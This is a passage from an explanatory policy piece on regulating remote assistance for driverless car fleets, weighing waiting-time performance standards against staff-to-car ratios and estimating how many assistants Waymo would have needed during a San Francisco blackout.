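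A performance standard would instead limit how long a car waits for an assistant. For example, a regulator could require an assistant to start work within one minute on every request that keeps a car stopped. The company could then meet the standard by hiring more people, improving its cars or changing the requests they send.

If such a standard required companies to answer 99% of requests in a month on time, the fleet in the earlier example would pass despite its blackout, because only 1,000 of its 300,000 answers (0.33%) were late. To catch those delays, the target would have to apply to each city and each hour, or to an emergency that the regulator specified in advance.

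One can also calculate how many staff a specified emergency would require. Waymo had 829 cars in the San Francisco outage area at some point during the blackout. Suppose a third of them, about 276, asked for help at once, and each request took 30 seconds. One assistant could start three requests within the first minute, so Waymo would need 92 assistants free for that city alone to start them all in that time. That is more than it had on duty for its whole fleet two months later. If better software meant that only a tenth of the cars asked for help, Waymo would need 28.

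A company could also meet the waiting-time target by having its cars request help less often than they should, so a regulator would need to track violations and near misses as well as waiting times.

A performance standard is harder to enforce than a staffing ratio because the regulator depends on data that companies now mostly treat as confidential. A low minimum number of staff could serve as a temporary safeguard while officials collect those data, if it counts assistants separately from remote drivers. One person for every three cars seems far too strict for a fleet whose cars resolve most problems without help. California could start by requiring companies to record the time of each request and each answer, as Germany already does for the manoeuvres its supervisors approve.
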